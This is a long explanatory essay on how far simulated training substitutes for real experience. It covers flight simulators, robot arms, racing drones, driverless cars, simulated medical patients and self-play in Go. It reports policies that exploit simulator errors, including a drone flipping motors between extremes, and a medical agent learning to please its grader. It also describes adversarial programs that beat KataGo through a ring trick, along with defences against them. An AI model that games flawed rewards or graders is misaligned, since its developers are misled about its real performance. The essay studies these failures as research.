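Many studies of simulator training provide little good evidence on transfer to real flying. Neal and colleagues found 26 experiments on aeroplane simulators from 2004 to 2018 that met their criteria, but only 10 tested the pilots in a real aircraft. The other 16 used a simulator for the final test, so they could not measure how many real hours the training saved.

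### Measuring the exchange for machines

The numbers from flight schools do not apply to an AI system such as Centaur. A student pilot may stop benefiting from a simple trainer after about ten hours, whereas a policy trained from scratch can keep improving for far longer. A machine is also more likely to exploit a simulator's errors. People may do so too, since Cross mentions unpublished Army data suggesting that too much simulator practice on a manoeuvre can reduce transfer.

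The ratio also compares a learner only with itself. Suppose a policy would need a million hours in real aircraft to reach some standard, but only ten if it first trained for a million hours in a simulator. Its ratio would be almost 1, which is an excellent result for the simulator. But a human pilot might reach the same standard in 1,000 hours. So even a ratio of 1 would not make Centaur's million simulated hours equivalent to a million hours of a pilot's experience.

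Nobody can measure the transfer effectiveness ratio directly for Centaur, because that would mean letting an untrained policy learn from scratch in a real Gripen. Waymo has driven a thousand simulated miles for every real one, but that figure only compares the distance driven in each setting. It isn't a transfer effectiveness ratio, because it doesn't measure how many real miles the simulated ones saved.

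The method does carry over, and robotics researchers can use it because a clumsy robot arm does little harm. They usually count demonstrations, which are recordings of the robot doing a task correctly, often with a person at the controls. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes an experiment with a robot arm that moves chess pieces. The researchers trained one copy of an existing robot-control model on 10,000 simulated demonstrations, then trained both that copy and the original model on the same sets of real demonstrations.

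With 128 real demonstrations, the copy with simulated practice succeeded in 18 of 25 trials and the original in 2. With 32, the copy succeeded 7 times and the original never gripped the king. With 256, the copy succeeded 14 to 17 times and the original 5 to 10 times, depending on how long they trained.

The practised copy did about as well with 32 real demonstrations as the original did with 256, so 10,000 simulated demonstrations replaced about 224 real ones, or 88% of the real data. That is roughly 45 simulated demonstrations for each real one. The estimate is imprecise because the researchers ran so few trials. It also applies only to a low standard of performance, since both versions failed most of the time with these amounts of data. The 224 real demonstrations were short, totalling less than half an hour of robot movement.

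Other methods give different rates. *Real2Edit2Real* (2025) reports that more than 300 demonstrations generated from a single real recording produced better policies than 50 real demonstrations. If the number was around 300, each generated demonstration replaced roughly 0.16 real ones, though the software edits a recording instead of simulating the task from scratch. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) is closer to Centaur's training, because its robots also practised in simulation by reinforcement learning. On a drawer-opening task, they matched or beat robots that only imitated demonstrations, even when those robots had far more real demonstrations.

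As with the plywood cockpit, a simulation can help without looking exactly like the real task. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found substantial benefits from simulated data that differed noticeably from the real scenes.

Many robotics experiments show that simulation helps without showing how much real experience it replaces. In *DreamFAR* (2026), researchers trained a robot to put three bags of chips in a basket. Adding 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled its score, to 63%. To calculate how many real demonstrations the simulated ones replaced, the researchers would also need to know how many real demonstrations alone would have reached 63%. They acknowledge that their test did not isolate the value of a simulated episode. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) compares methods under equal time budgets.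 With eight hours to collect data, robots that also learned from simulation and recordings of people succeeded up to 45 percentage points more often than robots trained on real-robot data alone. But the budget covers only the time spent on robots and people, so simulated data adds no hours to it.

A simulated hour costs an AI developer almost nothing, which changes the break-even point that Povenmire and Roscoe calculated. If a simulated hour costs one cent and a real flight hour costs $10,000 (round numbers for illustration), another simulated hour is worth buying as long as it saves more than a millionth of a flight hour, or 3.6 milliseconds. A sensible developer with a cheap simulator will therefore run a very large number of simulated hours, even when each extra hour improves the system very little.

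## How a simulator differs from the world it copies

A cheap simulated hour is a bargain only if what the policy learns in it also holds in the real world. Engineers call the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the world behaves, as it affects a trained policy, the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from the performance gap, which compares one policy's results in the two settings:

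performance gap = | average score in the simulator − average score in the real world |

A policy trained in a simulator with poor physics can still work in the real world if it tolerates the simulator's errors. Even a very good simulator can produce a policy that fails because its engineers left out one effect.

### Where the differences come from

A simulator computes motion in small time steps, using equations that simplify real physics. Most robot simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real frames bend under load and real joints are slightly loose. Contact is even harder to simulate. A rubber fingertip pressed against a block deforms, sticks and then slips, and its friction changes with speed. Simulators usually replace this behavior with a few contact points and springs, so a robot that grips a block well in simulation may drop a real one.

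Engineers can correct errors in a robot's geometry, such as the position of a joint, by modelling the machine more carefully. Errors in forces are harder to remove, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), and simulated motion can look right while being physically wrong. Shorter time steps reduce some of these errors but need more computing. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore simulate more hours by using longer time steps, but each hour will be less accurate.

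Simulators often add random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading, but real sensor errors depend on what the machine is doing and can last for some time. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology whose accelerometer could measure up to 16 g, or 16 times the acceleration of gravity. Hard turns and vibration pushed it past that limit, and the readings became so wrong that the drone lost track of its position and crashed several times.

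Delays matter most at high speed. The Delft team tested its software with a 17-millisecond delay on the camera images. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone would travel almost half a metre in that time. The typical position error was 29 centimetres for software that did not correct for the delays and 10 centimetres for software that did.

Real machines change with use. Gears wear, motors heat up, and a battery's voltage drops under load and with age, so the same command produces less force late in a flight than at the start. Few simulators include these effects. Many also leave out safety features, such as software that slows a robot when it loses its radio link.

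Some differences remain because nobody thought of them. Understanding AI gives the example of a simulated rocket whose designers forget that fuel sloshes around in the tank. To simulate a fault, engineers have to know about it, and if they know about it, they can often fix the rocket instead. This argument works well for design faults but less well for dangers that nobody can design away, such as an enemy missile. Much of the purpose of training is to prepare for known dangers of that kind.

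### How a policy exploits the errors

Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator, even when it earns that reward only because the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very highly this way and then be dangerous on a real robot.

One of the Delft team's early policies flew by switching the motors almost entirely between minimum and maximum power. The simulator's equations covered thrust, drag and motor speed but not temperature, so the switching did no harm in simulation. It was physically possible on the real drone too, but it overheated the motors. The engineers changed the reward to subtract points for large jumps in the motor commands, and later policies flew more smoothly.

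More training can make this problem worse. A longer search through possible behaviours is more likely to come across an error that pays.

### Why more hours do not close the gap

Suppose engineers use a simulator to estimate how often a policy will win real fights. On average, the squared error of their estimate is:

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here n is the number of simulated fights, and σ² is the variance of a single result, which reflects luck. The bias b is the difference between the simulator's win rate over infinitely many fights and the real win rate. More simulated hours increase n, which shrinks the second term but doesn't change b.

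The table shows a policy that wins 50% of real fights but would win 55% in the simulator. The bias is 5 percentage points, and the standard deviation (σ) of a single fight's result is about 50 points.

| Simulated fights | Error from luck (σ/√n) | Error from bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5 points | 5.02 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 5 points | 5.00 points |

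Going from 10,000 fights to a million improves the estimate by about 0.02 points. To get the error down to one point, the engineers would have to improve the simulator.

The formula describes an estimate for one fixed policy. The bias can grow during training, because training rewards high scores in the simulator whether they come from a good policy or from the simulator's errors.

A result in reinforcement-learning theory, the simulation lemma, limits how much harm a simulator's errors can do. If the simulator is nearly right about every single step, a policy's total score in simulation will be close to its total score in the real world. The possible difference grows with the square of the length of the task. For a task of H steps, each worth between zero and one point, one version of the lemma is:

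difference in total score ≤ ε × H² / 2

The symbol ε is the largest probability, in any situation, that the simulator and the world diverge at a given step. The task's length is squared because a longer task gives them more chances to diverge and leaves more points to lose once they do.

If ε is 0.1%, the simulator and the world have a 99.9% chance of staying together for one step. Their chance of staying together for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so they diverge in about 63% of runs. At 100 steps a second, 1,000 steps take ten seconds of flight. Over those steps, the lemma allows a difference of up to 500 points out of 1,000. With a simulator ten times as accurate, only about 10% of runs would diverge and the limit would fall to 50 points. Running the first simulator a million times would not change the 63% or the 500 points.

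### Why feedback limits the damage

These figures describe the worst case, in which everything after a divergence is lost. Real controllers usually do much better because they keep measuring the machine's position and correcting its course. Suppose an error in the simulator pushes a drone one centimetre further off course at every step. Without correction, the drone would be ten metres off after 1,000 steps. If its controller removes a tenth of the existing error at each step, the drone never gets more than about ten centimetres off course.

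During the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces differed substantially from those predicted by the basic simulator model, at times by more than 30%. The drone still stayed stable and finished the lap.

Feedback can't undo a collision, and it makes errors worse if the sensor readings are wrong. The Delft team flew its policies in simulation and on the real track, and the average lap times were close. Simulated crash rates were a less reliable guide to real ones, because the simulator did not reproduce the errors in camera-based position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

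Developers can check a simulator for this kind of problem by testing several policies both in simulation and in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores. A value near 1 means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality. If the value is near zero, a developer who raises the simulated score with another million hours of training has little reason to expect better performance in reality. Each measure of performance needs its own check, as the Delft results on speed and crashes show.

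### Measuring the machine and varying the simulator

The most direct remedy is to record the real machine in operation and adjust the simulator's numbers until it reproduces the recording. The Delft team fitted most of its drone's values to data from high-speed flights. To measure how the drone's uneven weight affected its rotation, the team removed the propellers, threw the drone spinning through the air and read its gyroscope. Engineers can test the adjusted simulator by feeding it the commands from a real run and measuring how far the simulated path drifts from the real one.

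Measurements are never exact, so many developers also use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator. At the start of each simulated run, the software draws new values for properties such as mass, drag and friction. The policy has to work across the whole range of values, and the developer hopes that the real machine lies inside that range. The Delft team varied most values by 40% to 50% in either direction. It also trained the drone to fly through gates with openings of about half a metre, although the real ones measured 1.5 metres. The smaller openings left a margin for error and made up for simulating the drone as a single point with no width.

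A policy trained with randomisation must cope with both a weak motor and a strong one, so it can't use the full power of either. The Delft team therefore had to trade speed against reliability. The team trained its fastest policy with narrower ranges for several of the randomised values.

OpenAI's robot hand made randomisation famous. In 2018 the company trained a policy to turn a block in the fingers of a humanlike hand to one requested position after another. All the training took place in simulation, though engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements of the real hand. On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block, got stuck or hit the limit of 50. A policy trained without randomisation reached a median of zero.

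The unrandomised policy needed about three years of simulated experience to become good in its own simulator, while the randomised one needed about a hundred. The extra 97 years or so made the policy more robust but not much better in simulation. More time in one simulator does not correct its bias, but time spread over many versions can produce a policy that tolerates the bias, which is an important exception to the rule about hours.

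In 2019 OpenAI had the hand solve a Rubik's Cube. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the software automatically widened the range of simulated conditions as the policy improved. A conventional algorithm chose which face to turn, and the policy learned to turn it. The policy again had no practice on the real hand. It had about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or about 114 million hours, which is more than a hundred times the figure that Lingemann gave for Centaur. The real hand then solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes but only 20% of the hardest ones.

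### Correcting the simulator with real data

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, relied on a different remedy. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, began with an ordinary simulator and then taught it the errors it was making. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
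2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position.
3. They compared the recordings with the simulator's predictions and built statistical models of the differences, one for the drone's motion and one for its estimates of its own position.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

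Repeating the procedure with new flights brought almost no further improvement. Kaufmann and colleagues state that they used the real-data corrections instead of randomising the drone's dynamics, although Aljalbout and colleagues list Swift among the successes of domain randomisation.

In a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, neither a policy without the corrections nor one trained with randomisation could finish a single lap. Swift finished in every condition and was only slightly slower in the harder ones. This simulated test used the kind of errors that Swift had trained on, so it favoured Swift. Giving the other methods the same model of sensor errors improved their results, but Swift was still the only one to complete the track reliably.

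Swift then raced three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and each race lasted three laps. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its best time was half a second faster than any human's. It lost four races by hitting a gate, four by colliding with its opponent and two because it was slower.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the match. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and could measure its own acceleration. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as fast as Swift's, and the pilots could often continue after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do. Swift also depended on the track looking much as it had during training.

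The 50 seconds cover only the final correction. Kaufmann and colleagues had already used flight data from the same track to fit the simulator's aerodynamics, and logs from the drone to model its motor controller. Even so, Swift needed little real or simulated experience. Assuming, for illustration, that each simulated step covered a hundredth of a second, the first round of training came to about 280 hours. Swift beat champions with a tiny fraction of the simulated practice that the robot hand needed to solve one in five hard cubes. It helped that the simulator was well corrected and that the task was easier, since a drone in flight doesn't touch anything.

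### Drone races since Swift

Swift raced on a track where its developers could install measuring equipment. A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed that advantage by banning outside positioning systems and allowing each drone only one camera. The Delft drone won the main event for autonomous drones, a time trial over two laps of an 11-gate track. It also beat three human world champions in a knockout on the same track, where its fastest run took just under 17 seconds.

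The official results show that crashes and other failures decided those races as much as speed did. None of the three humans recorded a finishing time in the heat against the Delft drone, and neither side recorded one in the final. The fastest human finishing time in the knockout was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was clearly quicker, but three single heats are little evidence of how often it would win.

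Bahnam and colleagues do not state how much flight data they used to fit their simulator. The network that found gates in the camera images trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. After a crash or repair, the team flew a cautious lap and used the images to recalibrate the camera's angle. The policy itself went from simulation to the real drone without further training.

A human pilot won the next human-against-machine final, in January 2026. Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five heats to four (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The drone hit a gate in the deciding heat and could not recover. It had set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Aaesha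 Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could interfere with its sensors. She said the team had trained its models with disturbances, but some problems only showed up after a real flight.

TII has not said how much real data went into that drone, and the race may not have tested simulated practice. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier TII racer that did not use a policy trained in simulation. It followed a precomputed path and used a mathematical model of the drone to recalculate its controls during the flight. So that it could recognise the gates on a new track, its developers labelled 80 images by hand and let software label most of the rest. Its best lap took 5.60 seconds, against 5.04 for the human pilot, who won their race.

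### World models for driving

Engineers can also replace a hand-written simulator with a world model, which is a learned copy of an environment. Some Atari programs practise in world models. A world model for driving learns from recordings and can pick up effects that nobody has written an equation for, as long as the recordings contain them. Aljalbout and colleagues note that world models need a great deal of data, often fail in unfamiliar surroundings, and accumulate errors over long predictions.

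In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model for driverless cars. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can take a recorded drive and steer the car differently, move other vehicles, or use a written instruction to change the weather. They can also generate scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

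Waymo reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of simulated miles. The simulated figure is imprecise, since the company had already reported 20 billion by 2021. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo explains that its software trains by reinforcement learning in simulation, while a separate process looks for poor driving on real roads and turns it into new training material. Waymo adds that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when they drive themselves.

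Waabi, a company that develops driverless trucks, has published a figure for how realistic its simulator is. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7%. To calculate it, Waabi records a real drive, builds a digital copy of the scene and lets the same driving software handle that scene in the simulator, usually for some tens of seconds. It then compares the two paths:

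realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The score measures how closely the truck's simulated path matches its real one, not how realistic the images look or how safely the truck drives. This is sensible because small errors in the simulated sensors, the other vehicles or the truck's own motion matter mainly if they change what the truck does. Urtasun argues that comparing overall statistics, such as how often a truck brakes hard, is a weaker test. A truck could brake hard equally often in the simulator and on the real road but for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and scraps of tyre on the road.

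Even so, 99.7% is hard to interpret. Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to, or how many tests were run. If it is relative to the distance travelled, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds would be off by 1.5 metres on average. An error of that size would rarely matter along the road, but a sideways error would put the truck partly in the next lane. The five examples she shows, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, are ordinary manoeuvres such as changing lanes and letting other vehicles merge. An average over such drives could stay very high even if the simulator were badly wrong about a rare emergency.

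Critics doubt that developers can show that such systems are realistic with so little outside evidence. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Ground truth means a record of what really happened, which engineers can use to check a prediction. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, objected to using simulated data both to build world models and to validate them, a practice she expects to cause deaths.

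Waymo's driving software, simulator and grading software all derive from one underlying model. If that model mispredicts how a loose mattress moves in the wind, all three could share the error, and the grading software would approve a manoeuvre that fails on a real road. Recordings of real drives can reveal such errors in situations that Waymo's cars have encountered, but the company has no recording of its own to check the simulated elephant against.

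Waymo replied to the critics by telling Axios that, over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that Waymo's whole method, including its real driving, produces a safe car where it operates. It is only indirect evidence about the simulator, because a car can have a good record even if its simulator is wrong about events the car has rarely or never encountered. Waymo also said that internal benchmarks showed its world model to be the most realistic yet, but it did not publish them.

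Waabi pointed to its 99.7% score, which is a more direct response to Koopman because every test behind it compares the simulator with a real drive. Urtasun largely shares the critics' premise. She told Tech Brew (2025), about a company that solves every case in an unrealistic simulator, "who cares, if it's not correlated with reality?" But these paired tests can cover only situations that a truck has already driven through, and developers want simulators largely to test new ones.

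## When the simulated part is other people

A drone simulator can start from equations for thrust and drag, but nobody has equations for how a worried patient answers a question. Many jobs depend on other people, such as patients, customers or opponents, and developers usually simulate these people in one of two ways. For conversations, they have a language model play the person from a written description, but the model may behave unlike the people it plays. For contests, they use self-play, where the system competes against a copy of itself, as Helsing did with Centaur, but the copy has the same weaknesses as the system.

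### Training on 57,000 invented patients

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall et al., August 2026) describes how Google trained an AI agent to conduct medical consultations by text. The name refers to residency, the years of supervised practice in which new doctors learn from thousands of patients. The agent began as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general language model that already had extensive medical knowledge. The training was meant to improve how it ran a consultation, including what it asked and when it stopped asking.

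To create each case, software drew the patient's age, home city and personality from population statistics and picked one of 81 common complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, then wrote a medical history, the correct diagnosis and a list of plausible alternatives, and checked the result for contradictions. The training set had 57,453 cases. In 5,000 of them, the patient held back a decisive fact unless the agent asked for it. Another 2,583 were adversarial, with patients who might play down an emergency, hide something or demand unsafe treatment.

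Gemini 3.5 Flash also played the patients. One of them, Wendi, is a 33-year-old with swollen lips who says only that she takes "a blood pressure pill". The model had instructions not to name the drug unless the doctor asked exactly which one it was. In a published training run, the agent asked, learned that she had started lisinopril two weeks earlier, and correctly identified the swelling as a dangerous reaction to the drug.

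The agent could exchange up to 60 messages with a patient and make eight tool calls, which are commands for tasks such as reading the chart or submitting a diagnosis and treatment plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the whole consultation:

reward = clinical quality (0 to 3) − penalties (0 to 3)

The treatment plan makes up a third of the quality score, the diagnosis two ninths, and history-taking, communication, record-keeping and conversational style one ninth each. In adversarial cases, missing a red flag (a sign of serious danger) lowers the score by three points, so a consultation with a quality score of 2.5 would end up at −0.5.

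The agent attempted each case several times, and the learning algorithm reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that case. Over the first 100 training steps, the typical consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23. The researchers had to penalise conversations of more than 30 turns, because the agent otherwise worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

### What the training improved

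Liévin and colleagues compared the trained agent with the base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash without this training, on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones.

| Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
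| Took a harmful action, adversarial cases | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated the case less urgent than it was, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. But the trained agent still missed them in almost a third of the adversarial cases. The gain in diagnosis is less certain, since the trained agent made 14 more good diagnoses in 200 cases and the margins of error overlap.

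These results mainly show that the agent learned to do what the grader rewarded, because the same software wrote and graded both the training and test cases. Google's models also played both the doctor and the patient, so a mistake about medicine could pass through every stage unnoticed. Liévin and colleagues therefore treat tests from outside the training system as their main evidence.

In the most convincing of these tests, clinicians wrote new cases, and board-certified physicians compared the two models' consultations without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent in 85 of 97 comparisons (87.6%) and the base model in 10. Both models ran inside software that experts had tuned for the base model, which makes the result more impressive. However, the physicians were reading conversations with simulated patients.

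The human ratings also exposed a bias in one of the automated graders. It typically scored the trained agent 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale when physicians preferred that agent, and still 0.31 points higher when they did not. The grader could detect a real difference in quality but overestimated it, probably because the agent had trained against similar grading software.

The skills also transferred to other simulated clinics. On a benchmark in which each patient returns for two further visits, the score for managing treatment rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, and the score for communication from 83.7% to 92.2%. The agent also did better on cancer cases, which were not part of its training. On AgentClinic, a benchmark with its own simulated patients, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on exam-style cases and from 53.5% to 60.0% on cases drawn from hospital records, though either of these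 two gains could be due to chance.

CRAFT-MD, another outside benchmark, helps to separate medical knowledge from interviewing skill. In one version the model reads a complete case description, and in another it has to question a simulated patient. When they had to name the diagnosis without a list of options, the base model scored 81.3% from the description and 58.1% from the interview, while the trained agent scored 84.5% and 62.8%. The gap between the two versions was about 23 percentage points for the base model and about 22 for the trained agent. The training seems to have raised scores on both versions a little without narrowing the gap much.

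### "Officially cooked"

Within days, a post on X cited the paper as evidence that doctors were "officially cooked", slang for finished, and called the system the "AlphaGo for medicine". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. The post drew over 31,000 views in 48 hours, according to Black Dot Research's *Does a new AI study mean doctors are being made obsolete?* (2026), which rated the claim false.

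The post correctly quoted 88% accuracy, 31% fewer missed red flags and a preference rate of 87.6%. But all three figures compare the trained agent with its base model, and no doctor competed against it. AlphaGo, by contrast, played a human champion in a real game of Go. Liévin and colleagues claim only that training in simulation made a capable model a better clinician, and they call for tests with human actors and then with real patients.

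### How simulated people differ from real ones

Customer service offers the most direct comparisons, because researchers can give the same task to a person and to a language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customers. The same AI agent served both the people and the models.

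The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave all their details at the start, and changed course without complaining when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched human customers. The best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of people was scored against another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing people, and four models trained specifically for such roles scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

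Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can either overstate or understate an agent's success with real ones. They chose 18 shopping tasks, spread evenly from those where the agent always failed with simulated customers to those where it always succeeded. The simulated average was therefore 50%, and with real American customers the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages differed by only 4.8 percentage points, but at a typical level of difficulty the two success rates differed by about 15 points. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of real customers on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%, but with 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed in simulation.

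Part of that last difference is probably luck. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times in simulation, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one in three chance of failing all five times (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Luck does not explain why the simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. The typical error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also got worse service from the agent.

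*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies the most common faults of simulated patients as revealing too much and varying too little. ResidencyRL addresses both by giving its patients hidden facts and varied personalities, and clinicians judged 99 of 100 of its consultations realistic. But a set of patients can be unrealistic even if each one is believable. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients answered individual questions differently from the real people, which the total scores did not reveal.

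An imperfect simulated patient can still be useful for practice. *The Average Patient* also describes a randomised study of more than ninety novice counsellors, in which practising with simulated clients improved their measured skill.

### Real people with invented illnesses

Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how members of the public make medical decisions with language models. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of three models or their usual sources, such as a web search. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Each participant received some of these and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home.

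When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026). For people using the same models, those figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. These participants chose the right action no more often than the people using their usual sources and were worse at identifying conditions, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

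Much of the knowledge was lost in the conversations. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and its answers mixed good advice with bad, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to a chatbot. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room.

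Users seem to have caused about half of the mistakes, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, so the trial is a useful warning for anyone who tests a medical system on complete, well-written cases. It is weaker evidence about current systems because the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R, which are now old. An agent trained to ask for missing facts, as in ResidencyRL, might do much better with the same people, but Liévin and colleagues did not test that.

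### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google has tested a related system, AMIE, with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which ran at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. AMIE is separate from the ResidencyRL agent and used ordinary Gemini 2.5 models without extra medical training, though its developers had refined its instructions partly through conversations with simulated patients.

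One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript. A physician watched every conversation live and would have stopped it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became seriously distressed or asked to stop.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, although they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. Zero stops in 100 is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, which involve some of the hardest conversations.

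Ninety-eight patients went on to see their doctor. Eight weeks later, three physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, its top three included it in 75%, and its first choice was correct in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source rated the lists of diagnoses from AMIE and the doctors about equally, and their ratings of the treatment plans showed no significant difference in safety or appropriateness. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

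The doctors had the advantage in this comparison because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's suggestions, while AMIE had only the chat. Every patient used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It does show that a system developed largely with simulated patients and actors could hold useful conversations with real patients under close supervision.

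### The blind spot of self-play

Like chess, Go is the same game on a computer as on a board, so it is a good place to look for weaknesses that come from the practice opponent. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

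Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. One of the researchers learned the trick and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

Self-play can leave a gap like this because both players evaluate positions the same way. If both copies wrongly rate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture one, so another million games between them may never produce the position that would correct the error.

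*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already started some of its practice games from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The table shows how each defence performed when the defending program searched very deeply before every move.

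| Defence | Against earlier attackers | Games lost to an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | no losses to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | lost a few per cent at most | 42% |
| Different type of network | lost 2.5% to the original attacker, with a shallower search | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks KataGo had already met and made new attacks harder to find. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games against a KataGo with a shallow search, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as deeply. None of the defences stopped every new attack, and most of the attacks that succeeded were variations on the same ring. Because changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability. They suggest training against a wider variety of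 opponents, but did not test this.

An attacker also needs a great deal of access. The Go attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could see how it evaluated each position. An enemy air force would not normally have a copy of Centaur, but it would have a strong reason to look for weaknesses. The trick against KataGo was also simple enough for a person to learn.

### When the outcome matters to the other person

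Most of the people in these tests had nothing at stake. Bean's participants were not ill, and the customers in the shopping tests were not spending their own money. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. They might describe a real pain more accurately than one they have read about, or they might be too frightened or embarrassed to describe it fully.

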